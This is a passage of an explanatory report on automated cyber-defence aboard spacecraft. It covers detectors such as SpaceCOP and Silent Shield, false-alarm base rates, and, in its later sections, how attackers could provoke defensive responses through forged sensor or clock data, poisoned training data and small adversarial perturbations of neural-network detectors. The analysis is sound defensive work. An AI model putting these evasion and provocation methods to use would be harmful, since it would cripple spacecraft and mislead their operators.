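# Automated cyber-response on spacecraft: the risks when detection is wrong or deceived

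## What automated cyber-response on a spacecraft is and why it is being built

Automated cyber-response on a spacecraft is a defensive action that the spacecraft's own software takes against a suspected cyberattack without a person's approval. The software might block a command, restart a computer, switch to a backup unit or shut the vehicle down to a minimal state. Companies have run similar tools on office networks for decades, usually called intrusion prevention, but the idea is much newer on spacecraft. Most public information about it comes from design papers, conference talks, company announcements and trade reporting. The consulting firm Deloitte has reported results from orbit, but for a system that detects attacks without acting against them.

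### How a spacecraft runs and protects itself

A satellite consists of a payload, which is the equipment that does its mission (such as a camera or radio relay), and the systems that keep the payload working. Flight software runs the spacecraft's computers and, through them, controls most of its other equipment. Attitude control keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way, usually with small thrusters and reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels that turn the spacecraft as they speed up or slow down. The spacecraft must point correctly to survive as well as to do its mission. If its solar panels face away from the Sun, they cannot charge the batteries, and once the batteries run flat, the heaters, computers and radio stop working. If its antenna points away from the Earth, operators may lose contact.

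Operators send instructions to a spacecraft over a radio channel called the command link, and the spacecraft sends back telemetry, which consists of measurements and status reports. They can usually exchange data only while a ground station has the spacecraft in view, a period called a ground contact, or pass. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and crosses the sky above any one station in roughly ten minutes or less, so an operator with a single station may have less than an hour of contact in a day. Operators with many stations, or with radio links between their satellites, have far more contact time.

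Spacecraft are often out of contact with the ground, so they have long had to handle some problems alone. Fault management, also called fault protection or FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery), detects failures on board and responds with fixed actions. For example, if a temperature crosses a limit, the software switches to the spare unit. When the problem is serious or its cause is unclear, the usual last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft maintains only power, temperature and communication and stops its mission work until people on the ground understand the problem. Spacecraft therefore already take drastic action without human approval, and automated cyber-response adds a suspected attack as a new trigger.

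### From a sensor reading to an action

Intrusion detection is monitoring that raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Automated response is action that software takes after the alarm without needing human approval. A spacecraft can have intrusion detection without automated response, in which case the alarm goes to the ground for someone to read.

In a November 2019 paper, Bailey, Speelman and colleagues at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space engineering, proposed a detector for spacecraft. It would watch telemetry, command sequences, the command receiver, traffic on the data lines that subsystems share, and the state of the flight software. It would look for signatures, which are patterns drawn from known threats and from weaknesses engineers have already found in the system. It would also use anomaly detection, in which a model learns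 typical operations from past data and flags departures from them.

Suppose an attacker has broken into an operator's control centre and sends a command telling a reaction wheel to apply a torque outside the mission's safe limits. Bailey and Tinney (2026) gave this command as an example in *SpaceCOP*, a talk at the hacker convention DEF CON that August. The spacecraft decrypts the message and confirms that it comes from an authorised sender and is correctly formatted. The command then passes onto the internal message channel that the flight programs share. Detection software reads it there, compares the torque with that wheel's limit and raises an alarm because the torque is too high.

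The response depends on how severe the designers consider the breach. Under the 2019 scheme, a minor violation produces only a telemetry message containing the rule broken, the raw data and a recommended action. An operator reads it at the next contact. A severe violation, or an anomaly score above a higher threshold, makes the onboard software act at once. Bailey and colleagues mentioned switching to redundant equipment, quarantining a command sequence, reloading the flight software and halting a suspect unit. For the wheel, the natural choice would be to hold back the command, provided the detector flags it before the wheel receives it. Otherwise, the response can only limit damage already under way. Operators then learn of the alarm and the action together, perhaps hours later.

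The 2019 paper gives an example for each level. In the first, a command receiver locks up while no valid ground station is in view. If the suspicious signal has failed decryption and authentication, nothing on board needs to react, though the ground should get the logs as soon as possible. In the second, the detector finds a known malware behaviour in the flight computer's memory, and the paper calls for an immediate automatic response. Both cases are fairly easy because the evidence is clear. The wheel command is harder to judge because its sender holds valid credentials, and an engineer might have had a reason to exceed the usual limit.

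Bailey and colleagues also wanted the response software to be part of fault management, because they saw both as doing the same job while looking for different signs. If the two were separate, they could react to the same event and work against each other. For instance, the fault software might restart a unit that the security software had just halted. The Aerospace Corporation has since added a rule against this to SPARTA, its public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. Under SPARTA's current definition of onboard detection and prevention, software must never carry out by itself a countermeasure that is incompatible with fault management. The definition is also more cautious about automation in general than the 2019 paper, and lets each mission choose autonomous, ground-directed or mixed responses according to the threat and the available ground support.

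In some designs, a spacecraft in safe mode relaxes its checks on incoming commands so that operators can rescue it more easily. SPARTA lists breaking in while a spacecraft is in safe mode as an attack technique. A proposed "cyber-safe mode" is meant to prevent this by starting from protected, verified software and leaving authentication and encryption on.

### The case for acting without the ground

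Bailey and Tinney began with the limits of encryption. Authentication checks who sent a command, not whether the command is safe or fits the mission. An attacker who has taken over a ground system or stolen valid credentials can therefore use the protected link as a legitimate operator would. Their other examples were a thruster firing outside its planned window, an exit from safe mode at an unexpected time, and an authorised command that switches off a protection. The 2019 paper compared spacecraft security to the early days of corporate security, when a firewall at the border was the only defence and an intruder who got past it could work undisturbed.

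A sceptic might reply that operators can watch for such things from the ground. Bailey and Tinney gave four reasons why this fails:

- The attack may take place outside a ground contact.
- The relevant data, such as a record of which processes the onboard computer is running, may never be in the telemetry.
- The ground system may itself be where the attack comes from.
- The effect may come faster than an operator can respond.

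They added that capable attackers will strike when telemetry is hard to get, so the gaps between contacts are more dangerous than they would be if attacks came at random.

Others closer to operations and procurement have backed parts of this list. Sky Troyer, who led space cyber integration at the Aerospace Corporation, said defenders had to wait for whatever came back from the satellite because nothing on board could do the work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Pentagon's Commercial Satellite Vendors* reported that Ernest Wong, a technical lead at the US Department of Homeland Security, described an onboard "detection gap" in November 2025 and said telemetry cannot reveal many attacks. Bandwidth is too scarce to send all the data to the ground. In a sponsored article from Federal News Network (2026), a speaker named Mihalko described Space Force plans for satellites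 to process their own logs and transmit only the anomalies. The plans go beyond reporting and include "automated policy-driven enforcement" on the spacecraft.

To illustrate the speed of attacks, Bailey and colleagues cited the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in 2019 that Russian hackers could complete a major breach in under 19 minutes. They acknowledged that the figure comes from ordinary computer networks, but a breach that fast would fit easily between two passes of a low-orbiting satellite.

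Artificial intelligence has since strengthened the argument about speed. Waterman's *DoD Must Embrace Autonomous On-Orbit Cyber Defense, DoD CIO Official Says* reports on a senior Pentagon official's speech to CyberSat, a satellite security conference. The official said that adversaries already use machine learning to discover zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders do not yet know about, and that the Pentagon and its contractors would have to fully embrace autonomous defence in orbit to keep military space systems running through such attacks. Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks* covers remarks about the whole country by an intelligence lead at the White House's cyber office, who said that faster and larger attacks mean it is no longer viable for analysts to see an attack and then write a rule against it, as they traditionally have.

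Advocates also think automated cyber-response is easier on a spacecraft than in an office. Operators schedule their work well in advance and seldom depart from vetted procedures, so Bailey and Tinney expect software to learn what normal activity looks like. They weigh this advantage against limited computing power and storage, updates that can be risky, and intermittent contact.

These reasons do not support detection and action equally. If vital data never reaches the ground, a detector on board that stores its findings until the next pass is enough. This works less well if the control centre is compromised, because the alarm may go straight to the attacker. The argument for acting without approval rests mainly on timing, and it holds for attacks that do lasting harm before anyone could respond. Bailey and Tinney call automated response "no longer optional" on one of their slides, but they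 do not estimate how many attacks are of that kind. Most of the people who make the case for such systems build, fund or buy them.

Some people in the same circles have doubts. The White House's *Space System Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of workshops with the space industry, reported that many companies questioned whether common intrusion detection tools are accurate enough, or light enough, for space missions. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants AI to make some defensive decisions on the fly for military networks on Earth. But he told reporters that the Pentagon is not ready to allow this at scale, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. He worries that an adversary could poison or hijack the system that makes the decisions. He plans to have people approve the rules that AI proposes at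 first, then let some run automatically once operators trust them.

### What the rules require

The United States has put onboard detection into its rules for national-security satellites. The Committee on National Security Systems, an inter-agency body chaired by a Pentagon representative, finished revising its policy, CNSSP-12, in August 2025. Defense Daily's *New National Space Cybersecurity Policy Emphasizes Intrusion Detection and Response* described the new emphasis on detection and monitoring. Bailey told the CyberSat audience that November that the policy and its accompanying instructions now require real-time onboard intrusion detection and prevention systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They also require hardware that guarantees a secure reboot and a way to manage security patches. The rules apply to commercial operators if US military services or intelligence agencies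 use their products.

President Biden's January 2025 order asked the committee to consider intrusion detection among other controls. President Trump's June 2025 order removed the list of specific controls, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* noted, but the committee still included detection.

It is less clear whether the rules require automatic action. On Earth, "prevention" normally means that the tool blocks an attack by itself. SPARTA, though, uses the same term for systems whose responses are directed from the ground, so a satellite that raises an alarm and waits for orders might comply. Enforcement looks weak in either case. Bailey asked the vendors in his audience whether anyone was holding them to account, and answered "Probably not." Outside the national-security rules, the pressure is more indirect. Bailey and Tinney found more than 40 entries in NIST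 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, that together "should" (their quotation marks) lead a programme to put detection and prevention on the spacecraft.

The clearest European link to this debate is TR-03184, a space security guideline published by Germany's federal information security office, the BSI. ExecutiveGov reported that the Aerospace Corporation has mapped SPARTA's defences to it. The mapping only matches one list of measures with another, so it does not settle whether the guideline, or any European Union law, requires operators to install onboard detection or to let the software act alone.

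### What has flown, and whether it acts

Practice lags behind the rules. At CyberSat in 2025, Johnathon Martin, an official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, asked how many systems have intrusion detection in space or even on the ground, and how many have prevention tied into fault management. He found it "concerning" that these are not standard after 50 years, Via Satellite (2025) reported. Bailey (2025), a paper written with the Department of Homeland Security, listed protection in orbit among the capability gaps that research should close.

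Work on closing that gap goes back at least to DEF CON 29 in 2021, where the Aerospace Corporation demonstrated onboard cyber defence with a prototype CubeSat, a small, standard-sized satellite. SpaceCOP, its most developed successor, came from research funded by Homeland Security. At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Aerospace announced the release of an open-source version as an add-on to the Core Flight System, NASA's reusable flight software. A closed-source version runs in a separate environment and works with other flight software. SpaceCOP monitors commands, files, memory and processes for behaviour that looks hostile, then stores a report on board until someone requests it.

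Bailey and Tinney called prevention "the next big step" for SpaceCOP, but added, "Easier said than done!" They said each mission has to decide how much risk it will accept from actions such as blocking commands or quarantining files before the software may take them, and the tool must be adjustable to that decision. They also want machine learning to choose the right response to each indicator. That choice could also be wrong, so the software could identify an attack correctly and still respond in a harmful way.

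In March 2025, Deloitte launched Deloitte-1, a 22-pound satellite carrying a prototype detector called Silent Shield. The detector sits behind a diode that lets data pass in only one direction. It can monitor the satellite and alert ground controllers, but it has no path for sending anything back into the satellite's software, so a false alarm can waste an operator's time without switching anything off.

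Deloitte's specialists wrote 20 attacks of increasing difficulty for the satellite. By autumn 2025 they had launched six, and Silent Shield had detected them all, according to Ryan Roberts of Deloitte in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit*. These tests ran on a real spacecraft, but there were few of them. The company that built the detector also wrote the attacks and gave the attackers their initial access, and Roberts wanted outsiders to try next because "We don't want to be grading our own homework." The six detections also don't show how often the system raises an alarm when nobody is attacking, which is the figure that matters most if an alarm is to trigger a response.

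Roberts openly wants Silent Shield to trigger responses. Later versions might "Turn off a payload, put it in safe mode, reorient the satellite," choosing from a list of actions that people have approved in advance. Deloitte launched two more satellites on 29 March 2026, and Deloitte (2026) announced a software-only Silent Shield for satellites already in service, along with AI tools to "identify anomalies and respond faster". The company did not say there whether any version now acts on its alarms. The question matters more for the software-only product, because a software update cannot add a physical diode and some other barrier would have to take its place.

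Proof Labs, a start-up in New Mexico, is developing a detector called CROO for the Space Force and has licensed SpaceCOP's technology for it. The company expects CROO to grow from spotting anomalies into a full set of defensive tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory has been considering a cyber-hardened satellite, STAR-FISH, and would judge companies' proposals partly on how quickly the satellite responds and recovers, according to Defense Daily's *Response and Recovery Time Two Criteria for AFRL STAR-FISH Effort*. Judging response time will tend to favor designs that act without waiting for a person.

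SpaceCOP and the diode-bound Silent Shield only report, so neither can yet harm a spacecraft by reacting wrongly to an alarm. Detection alone can still do damage, however. Jacob Oakley, a technical director at the security firm Sixgen, recalled an academic experiment in which the intrusion detection tool filled the spacecraft's hard drive with logs, and the team had to shut the experiment down almost at once. His account appears in *AI Powered On Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense*, an article in the space and defence company Kratos' own magazine. It is second-hand, gives no mission name or date, and involves no automatic response to an attack. The article is otherwise enthusiastic about autonomy, but it concedes that false alarms which set off defensive responses "could be worse than the threats themselves".

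## How false alarms arise without an attacker

A detector raises a false alarm when harmless activity fits its definition of an attack. An engineer may have set a limit too tight, a sensor may have failed, or the spacecraft may be doing something for the first time. Attackers can also provoke alarms, but false alarms are a problem even without an attacker if software acts on them.

The evidence on false alarms without an attacker comes from design slides, simulations, laboratory prototypes and ordinary spacecraft telemetry. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for an intrusion detector monitoring a satellite in orbit.

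### How a detector decides

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. In *Stargate*, Ramsey, Gonzalez-Cortes and López-Morales (2026) describe a firewall for the CubeSat Space Protocol, a messaging standard they found in use on 104 operational satellites. It guards the link between the ground and the spacecraft, but an onboard detector could use the same kind of rules. For each packet, the firewall checks which subsystems the sender may contact, which commands it may use, and whether the command is appropriate at that time. A command fails this last check if it arrives outside a scheduled ground contact or switches on a payload during safe mode.

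On a virtual testbed modelled on a real CubeSat mission, the firewall blocked all 11 attacks. That result does not show whether the firewall would also refuse commands that operators need. For example, Ramsey and colleagues class a change of operating mode during safe mode as possible abuse, but operators have to change the mode to end safe mode. A spacecraft in trouble may also need an unscheduled contact through a borrowed antenna, which a rule could mistake for an attack.

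A threshold rule raises an alarm when a measurement passes a set limit, such as when a program uses more than a certain share of the processor. Tightening the limit catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Few signatures of known attacks exist for spacecraft because many past incidents are classified or undocumented, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace's SPARTEND Integrates Space-Cyber Threat Knowledge with Autonomous Detection*. The company has therefore added "indicators of behaviour" to SPARTA. These describe suspicious things a spacecraft might do, such as accepting a valid command outside its approved window or writing unexpectedly to the memory it starts up from.

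In an earlier DEF CON talk, *Hacking Space to Defend It*, Tinney and Bailey (2025) explained how their team wrote the first 200 or so indicators. They started from the 50 SPARTA techniques with the highest risk scores, attacked flight-like systems and recorded what changed. They describe the indicators as probabilistic. Each technique has several, and one of them firing does not mean that the attack is under way. An indicator is therefore weaker evidence than a match with known malware, for which the 2019 Aerospace paper recommended an immediate response.

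An autoencoder is a neural network used for anomaly detection. It compresses each message into a few numbers and then rebuilds the message from them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal messages well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector adds up the squared differences between the message and the rebuilt copy, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Engineers often choose the alarm threshold from the network's errors on normal data. If they set it so that 99.9% of normal messages fall below it, one in a thousand will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed since training. The network also cannot distinguish a dangerous message from one that is merely unlike its training data.

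### SpaceCOP as a worked case

SpaceCOP combines all these methods. Bailey and Tinney describe six monitors that run side by side inside one flight program:

- The command monitor looks for unknown message types, floods of messages, odd packet times, and commands that change a sensor's state or carry unusual values.
- The file monitor compares the contents and fingerprints of files in critical directories, and alerts if a file appears, changes or disappears.
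- The disk monitor checks that free storage stays above a set level.
- The memory monitor looks for programs that use more than a set amount.
- The system monitor checks each program's processor use and notices when a new process starts.
- The system-call monitor watches the requests that programs make to the operating system.

Some of these conditions also arise in ordinary operations. A software update changes files, and an application that restarts after a crash creates a new process. Unless operators can tell the detector about planned work, they should expect alerts whenever they maintain the spacecraft.

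The developers base each rule on an attack technique in SPARTA. They work out what an attacker using the technique would do, pick an indicator of that behaviour, and write a check on the onboard data that would reveal it. Tinney and Bailey showed the code for one check, which looks for an unexpected change in the spacecraft's clock. The software stores the time at start-up. At each later check, it compares the clock with the stored time, reports the difference if it exceeds a threshold, and then stores the new reading for the next comparison. The threshold starts at five seconds, and operators can change it by command.

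Because the software updates its stored time at every check, the rule catches jumps but would miss a slow drift. A forged navigation signal that moved the clock by ten seconds would trigger the alarm, but so would a faulty signal or an operator correcting a clock that was ten seconds slow. Raising the threshold before the correction would avoid the alarm but would also hide a forged change of the same size.

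When a rule fires, SpaceCOP writes a report in a standard format for threat data, with the time, the location and any relevant artefacts. Bailey and Tinney marked the artefacts as a "big TBD", so they had not settled what evidence to attach. An alert that reported only a clock jump would give an operator little evidence for judging whether a fault had caused it.

The first release also has an early version of machine learning, with a separate autoencoder for each type of command and telemetry. A wheel command with an abnormal torque would go to the wheel's own model, which can also show which value looked wrong. In the teaching materials, the models learn from a "normal behavior script", a prepared sequence of ordinary operations. Any legitimate operation that the script leaves out will look abnormal.

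Every mission also has to match the general indicators to its own data. Tinney and Bailey tested whether software could do this for DARS, another Aerospace detector. The software produced 90,598 matches from 92,450 distinct names for telemetry readings, but that count does not show how many matches were correct. Bailey and Tinney describe setting limits with a language model that searches a spacecraft's design documents for "normal" values. Either method can put a bad rule on board, and a rule with the wrong limit will raise a false alarm each time the healthy spacecraft crosses it.

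The team tested SpaceCOP in NOS3, a NASA spacecraft simulator, where it detected a rogue flight program and ransomware. They also ran their detections under normal conditions to reduce false alarms, but the slides don't show how many remained.

### Faults that look like attacks

Bailey and Tinney list five observations that could have either kind of cause:

| What the detector sees | Ordinary cause | Attack |
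|---|---|---|
| Clock changes unexpectedly | Oscillator drift, navigation fault or bad time update | Forged time signal or altered clock |
| Sensor value is abnormal | Radiation upset, failed sensor or calibration error | Altered sensor data |
| New process or system call | Restart, software defect or maintenance | Malware or abuse of privileges |
| Processor or memory use spikes | Fault recovery, software loop or heavier workload | Ransomware or deliberate exhaustion |
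| Packets arrive late or go missing | Radio conditions, congestion or a handover between links | Jamming or flooding |

A radiation upset happens when a charged particle flips a bit in memory or disturbs a circuit. If the bit belongs to a stored temperature, the reading may jump by an implausible amount, and an attacker who overwrites the same memory can produce the same jump. Bailey and Tinney warn on a slide that "An anomaly is evidence, not attribution", so a detector needs context to tell the causes apart.

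Machine learning does not remove the ambiguity between faults and attacks. In *Beyond Obscurity*, Davis, Slay and Arachchilage propose a model that represents the spacecraft's current state as a vector and scores how closely its direction matches that of a learned normal state. They expect both faults and attacks to lower this score. Telling faults from attacks would require a second stage trained on known attacks, and they have not yet tested the proposal on a spacecraft.

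One way to get context is to compare sources. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Proof Labs' CROO detector is meant to infer an attack from data that the attacked device did not produce. If a reaction wheel reports a normal speed while the star tracker shows the spacecraft turning, one of the two is wrong. This comparison protects against a hacked wheel that falsifies its readings and helps locate faults, but a wheel with a broken speed sensor would produce the same disagreement as a hacked one.

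A second approach is to wait until several indicators fire together. If two indicators each misfired independently once in 10,000 checks, both would misfire on the same check only once in 100 million. But one fault can set off many indicators at once. A computer that crashes and restarts may start new processes, use a lot of processor time while it recovers, drop packets and come back with the wrong time. These symptoms match four of the five rows in the table, so a bad crash could look like an attack confirmed by several indicators.

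Fault management could help here because it would often have information that a restart had just happened. Bailey and Tinney say that reducing false alarms is one reason to connect the two systems, but they do not measure the benefit.

### Why normal behaviour keeps changing

Bailey and Tinney expect spacecraft to be easier to model than offices, but they recommend against static thresholds because a command safe in one mode can be catastrophic in another. They want detectors to account for the spacecraft's mode and mission phase, learn from unusual operations as well as routine ones, and adapt over the mission's life.

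Engineers often have to define normal behaviour before they have seen the spacecraft operate in space. In their research review *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib (2026) say that a baseline is hard to establish before launch because the space environment varies so much, and that normal behaviour then changes over the mission. Solar panels produce less power as radiation damages them, batteries hold less charge, and reaction wheel bearings may develop more friction. A torque that looked excessive in the first year might be normal for a worn wheel in the eighth.

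Rare events are harder for a detector to learn than gradual ageing. A satellite may fire its main engine only a few times, and some recovery procedures run for the first time during a real emergency, so the training data may contain one example of such an event or none. False alarms are therefore likely to cluster around manoeuvres, software updates and recoveries, when an automatic block or restart could do more harm than usual. A false-alarm rate averaged over a quiet year would not show this clustering.

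Letting the baseline adapt solves part of the problem. DARS already learns a separate model of normal telemetry for each satellite, and the Aerospace Corporation says it has given early warning of irregular patterns on the Suomi weather satellite and several of its successors. The company does not say how many of these warnings had harmless causes. A model that quickly accepts new behaviour could also come to accept an attacker's.

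### Rare attacks and frequent checks

Even a detector that is seldom wrong can produce mostly false alarms if it checks often and attacks are rare. For example, a detector that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it misfires on one harmless check in 10,000, it will raise about 53 false alarms a year. If one real attack comes every ten years and the detector catches 95% of attacks, it will raise roughly one true alarm per decade, so only about 0.2% of its alarms will be real.

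In general, the share of alarms that are real is cA / (cA + fN), where A is the number of attacks a year, c is the chance of catching each one, N is the number of harmless checks a year and f is the false-alarm rate per check. With the other figures unchanged, the result depends heavily on f:

| Harmless checks that raise an alarm (illustrative) | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
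|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.53 | 15% |
| 1 in 5.5 million | 0.095 | 50% |

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share in the first row, which would still be about 0.2% if the detector caught every one. Stefan Axelsson made this argument for ordinary computer systems in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. When attacks are rare, a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

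The base rate, the share of checked events that are attacks, may be much higher for some satellites. If a military satellite faced ten attacks a year, the share of alarms in the first row that are real would rise from 0.2% to 15%. Other evidence can also make an alarm more likely to be real. An operator who learns that someone has broken into the control centre should take the next alarm much more seriously, but onboard software will usually lack that information unless someone sends it up.

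The arithmetic also treats each check as independent, which is too simple. A stuck sensor may raise an alarm every minute for a week, producing 10,080 alarms from one fault. Software can group repeated alarms, but a rule that waits for several in a row would not screen out this kind of fault. Whether 0.2% is too low to act on depends on how much harm the action would do if the alarm is false and how much harm a delay would do if it is real.

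### What tests have measured

The measured false-alarm rates for satellites are far above those in the table. The most relevant recent figure comes from *Integrated Cyberattack Detection for Satellites* (Jauernig, 2026), which presents a detector developed by the security company SANCTUARY Systems and the space company GMV. The detector is a small autoencoder with 8,465 parameters that monitors the system bus, the data line shared by a satellite's units. On a laboratory prototype, it wrongly flagged 2.82% of benign traffic.

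The abstract gives computing time per "analysis window", a slice of bus traffic, and the error rate presumably applies to the same windows. At one window a minute, 2.8% would mean about 40 false alarms a day. The prototype needs at most 240 milliseconds per window, so it could check much more often. The autoencoder works alongside simple rules and a monitor for the computer's logs. The full system may do better, but the abstract gives no combined false-alarm rate.

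Most studies give an F1 score as their main result instead, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught. Jauernig reports 89.88% for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and 82.95% for attacks that corrupt part of a message. An F1 score depends on how many attacks are in the test. Suppose a detector flags 2.82% of normal windows and catches 95% of attacks. In a test with equal numbers of normal windows and attacks, 97% of its alarms would be real. With one check a minute and one attack a decade, about one alarm in 156,000 would be real.

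*Machine Learning in Satellite Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a page from the AI consultancy AI Superior, attributes a false-alarm rate of 3.72% to "CubeSat intrusion detection" and warns that false alarms can trigger unnecessary manoeuvres. The figure comes from *Deep learning approach for interruption attacks detection in LEO satellite networks*, by Sitouah, Merazka and Hedjazi (2023), who did not study CubeSats. They simulated a communications network of three low-orbit satellites and 20 ground terminals, with flooding attacks, jamming and bad weather. Their detector classified network traffic, so the test did not cover commands to a spacecraft or the behaviour of its flight software.

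The 3.72% false-alarm rate comes from traffic captured at one simulated satellite, with each record describing a single packet. With traffic from the whole network, the best false-alarm rate was 0.014%. The two datasets also differ in length and content, so the difference in coverage may not explain all of the gap. But a detector onboard a satellite would have only the traffic captured there.

Packet size also made the attacks easy to recognise. Flood packets were 4,000 to 5,000 bytes long, while normal packets never exceeded 635 bytes. Real attackers would have little reason to make their traffic so distinctive.

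Sitouah and colleagues then ran the detector in near-real time with two settings. The cautious setting raised a flood alarm only if at least 20% of all captured traffic and 70% of a single flow looked like an attack. It raised no alarms on normal traffic in the two minutes reported. The detector checked every 30 seconds, so this was about four checks, and a detector that misfired half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all. The sensitive setting labelled 2% to 6% of normal traffic as flooding and 21% to 28% of normal packets as jammed. The researchers concluded that the sensitive setting "should never be a proactive system" because it would raise so many false alarms.

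*Distributed intrusion detection system for CubeSats*, a 2024 paper by Fayyaz and colleagues, reports F1 scores for three kinds of attack, ranging from 87.66% for replay attacks to 99.59% for denial of service. In a replay attack, someone records a legitimate message and sends it again later. The team tested the detector on an engineering model, a ground copy of the satellite, but trained it on drone data, which they warn may raise the false-alarm rate on a CubeSat. The satellite was due to launch in late 2024, but no public confirmation was found that the detector ran in orbit.

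Studies of ordinary telemetry faults have used better data. Several drew on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency test satellite. Using its real magnetometer and light-sensor readings, one group classified 98.4% of samples correctly with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Another reached 95.3% with a neural network that reads data in sequence. A third trained its model on board the satellite and reached a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is the average of the success rates on normal and faulty data, so the two error rates averaged 11%. The studies set different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, and Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the last result partly to too little variety in the training data. None of the studies tested for attacks, and their accuracy figures do not separate false alarms from missed faults.

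### From the laboratory to orbit

These rates will probably change in orbit. Radiation adds noise to telemetry, as Kratos notes, and a simulation may reproduce that noise poorly. A detector also has to share a small computer with the mission's other work, and Fayyaz and colleagues found little evidence of how the two affect each other. They say that the one detector built specifically for CubeSats has not been thoroughly tested under realistic mission conditions.

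Good training data are also scarce. Davis and colleagues point out that the public part of one well-known satellite security dataset contains no normal satellite traffic, so nobody can use it alone to measure false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that BigBear has produced 1.2 million rows of data for a simulated wildfire-watching satellite, both in normal operation and under attack, and plans to share them. Different teams could then test on the same data, but the normal periods would still be simulated.

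False-alarm rates could also fall once a detector is in orbit. A detector that learns from one satellite can adjust to that satellite's quirks, and operators can remove rules that keep raising false alarms. Deloitte has started sending data from Silent Shield to computers on the ground for this purpose, according to Kratos.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough would take a long time. If the detector runs without a false alarm, its true rate is below about three divided by the number of checks, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000 checks, a satellite checking once a minute would need about 21 days without a false alarm. For one in a million, it would need 5.7 years. A hundred identical satellites could collect that many checks in three weeks, but those weeks might not include an engine burn, a major software update or a recovery from safe mode.

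## How an attacker can provoke the defence

An attacker who cannot damage a spacecraft directly may be able to cause damage by triggering its automated defence. Suppose onboard software switches off any unit that seems to be sending hostile messages. An attacker who can make a healthy star tracker appear to send such messages can then get the spacecraft to switch it off. An alarm that an attacker provokes for this purpose is called an induced alarm.

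False-alarm rates are a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker chooses what triggers the defence and when, such as just before an engine burn or just after the day's last ground contact. A more accurate detector may not help. If an attacker forges a navigation signal that disrupts the spacecraft's clock, an alarm about the clock is correct, and the harm comes from the response.

SPARTA lists a threat called "Using fault management system against you." Its examples include forcing a safe mode that bypasses encryption, falsifying telemetry so that people on the ground take the wrong action, and flying another spacecraft close enough to trigger safe mode. Automated cyber-response would give attackers more triggers of this kind. SPARTA includes theoretical techniques as well as ones demonstrated in laboratories, workshops and exercises in orbit, so an entry does not mean that anyone has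 attacked a working mission that way. There seems to be no public case of an attacker provoking an automated response on a spacecraft, and the evidence comes from recorded telemetry, simulators and security tools on Earth.

There are four main routes, and they require different kinds of access:

| Route | What the attacker must already control |
|---|---|
| False inputs to a sensor or clock | A transmitter that reaches the navigation receiver, a spacecraft that can come close, or a component on board |
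| Activity that resembles an attack | A channel that the detector watches, such as the command link or the internal message channel |
| Too many alerts | The same kind of channel, for long enough to set off many alerts |
| Tampered training data or model | The telemetry archive, the training process or the finished model, and sometimes a way to activate a hidden trigger later |

### False readings from sensors and clocks

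An attacker can provoke the defence without access to the spacecraft's computers by forging a signal from outside. A forged navigation signal, for example, can shift the clock of a spacecraft that relies on it and trigger a rule like SpaceCOP's. SPARTA suggests that a sudden, unexplained change in a navigation satellite's orbit data could indicate forgery and "warrant further analysis". Analysis is safer than an automatic shutdown, because switching off the navigation receiver would turn a passing disturbance into a longer loss of navigation.

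*SATversary* (2025) examines a similar problem in receivers, where attackers target a system that authenticates satellite messages by comparing them with stored examples. One aim is to add interference that makes genuine messages look less like the examples, so that the system rejects the communication it is supposed to protect.

An attacker could also forge sensor data from inside the spacecraft. Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026), in *Silent Subversion*, put a rogue component into NOS3, the NASA simulator in which the Aerospace team tested SpaceCOP. The component passed the normal integration process and forged star tracker readings, which the simulated ground station accepted as genuine. To stay hidden, the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the real device, including its message format and timing, how to silence it, and which readings would fit the orbit. Otherwise, the forged data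 would fail to integrate or show visible inconsistencies.

An attacker who wants to trigger an alarm needs much less of this knowledge, because the detector flags inconsistencies. Comparing the star tracker with the reaction wheels, as Proof Labs plans to do, would reveal the mismatch, but a response that halted one of them might halt the healthy one.

Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case of a component in orbit generating false telemetry. The closest precedent they give is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Stuxnet falsified data to prevent alarms, and there is much less precedent for falsifying data to trigger them.

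### Small changes that upset a learned model

When the detector is a neural network, the false readings can look plausible. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate, for each reading, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the detector's error. Shifting each reading slightly in the direction that increases the error can then produce a large total error.

The best evidence on spacecraft data comes from Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*. They attacked a fault detector that the Korea Aerospace Research Institute used for its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. The detector predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. They changed each measurement by at most about a tenth of its standard deviation.

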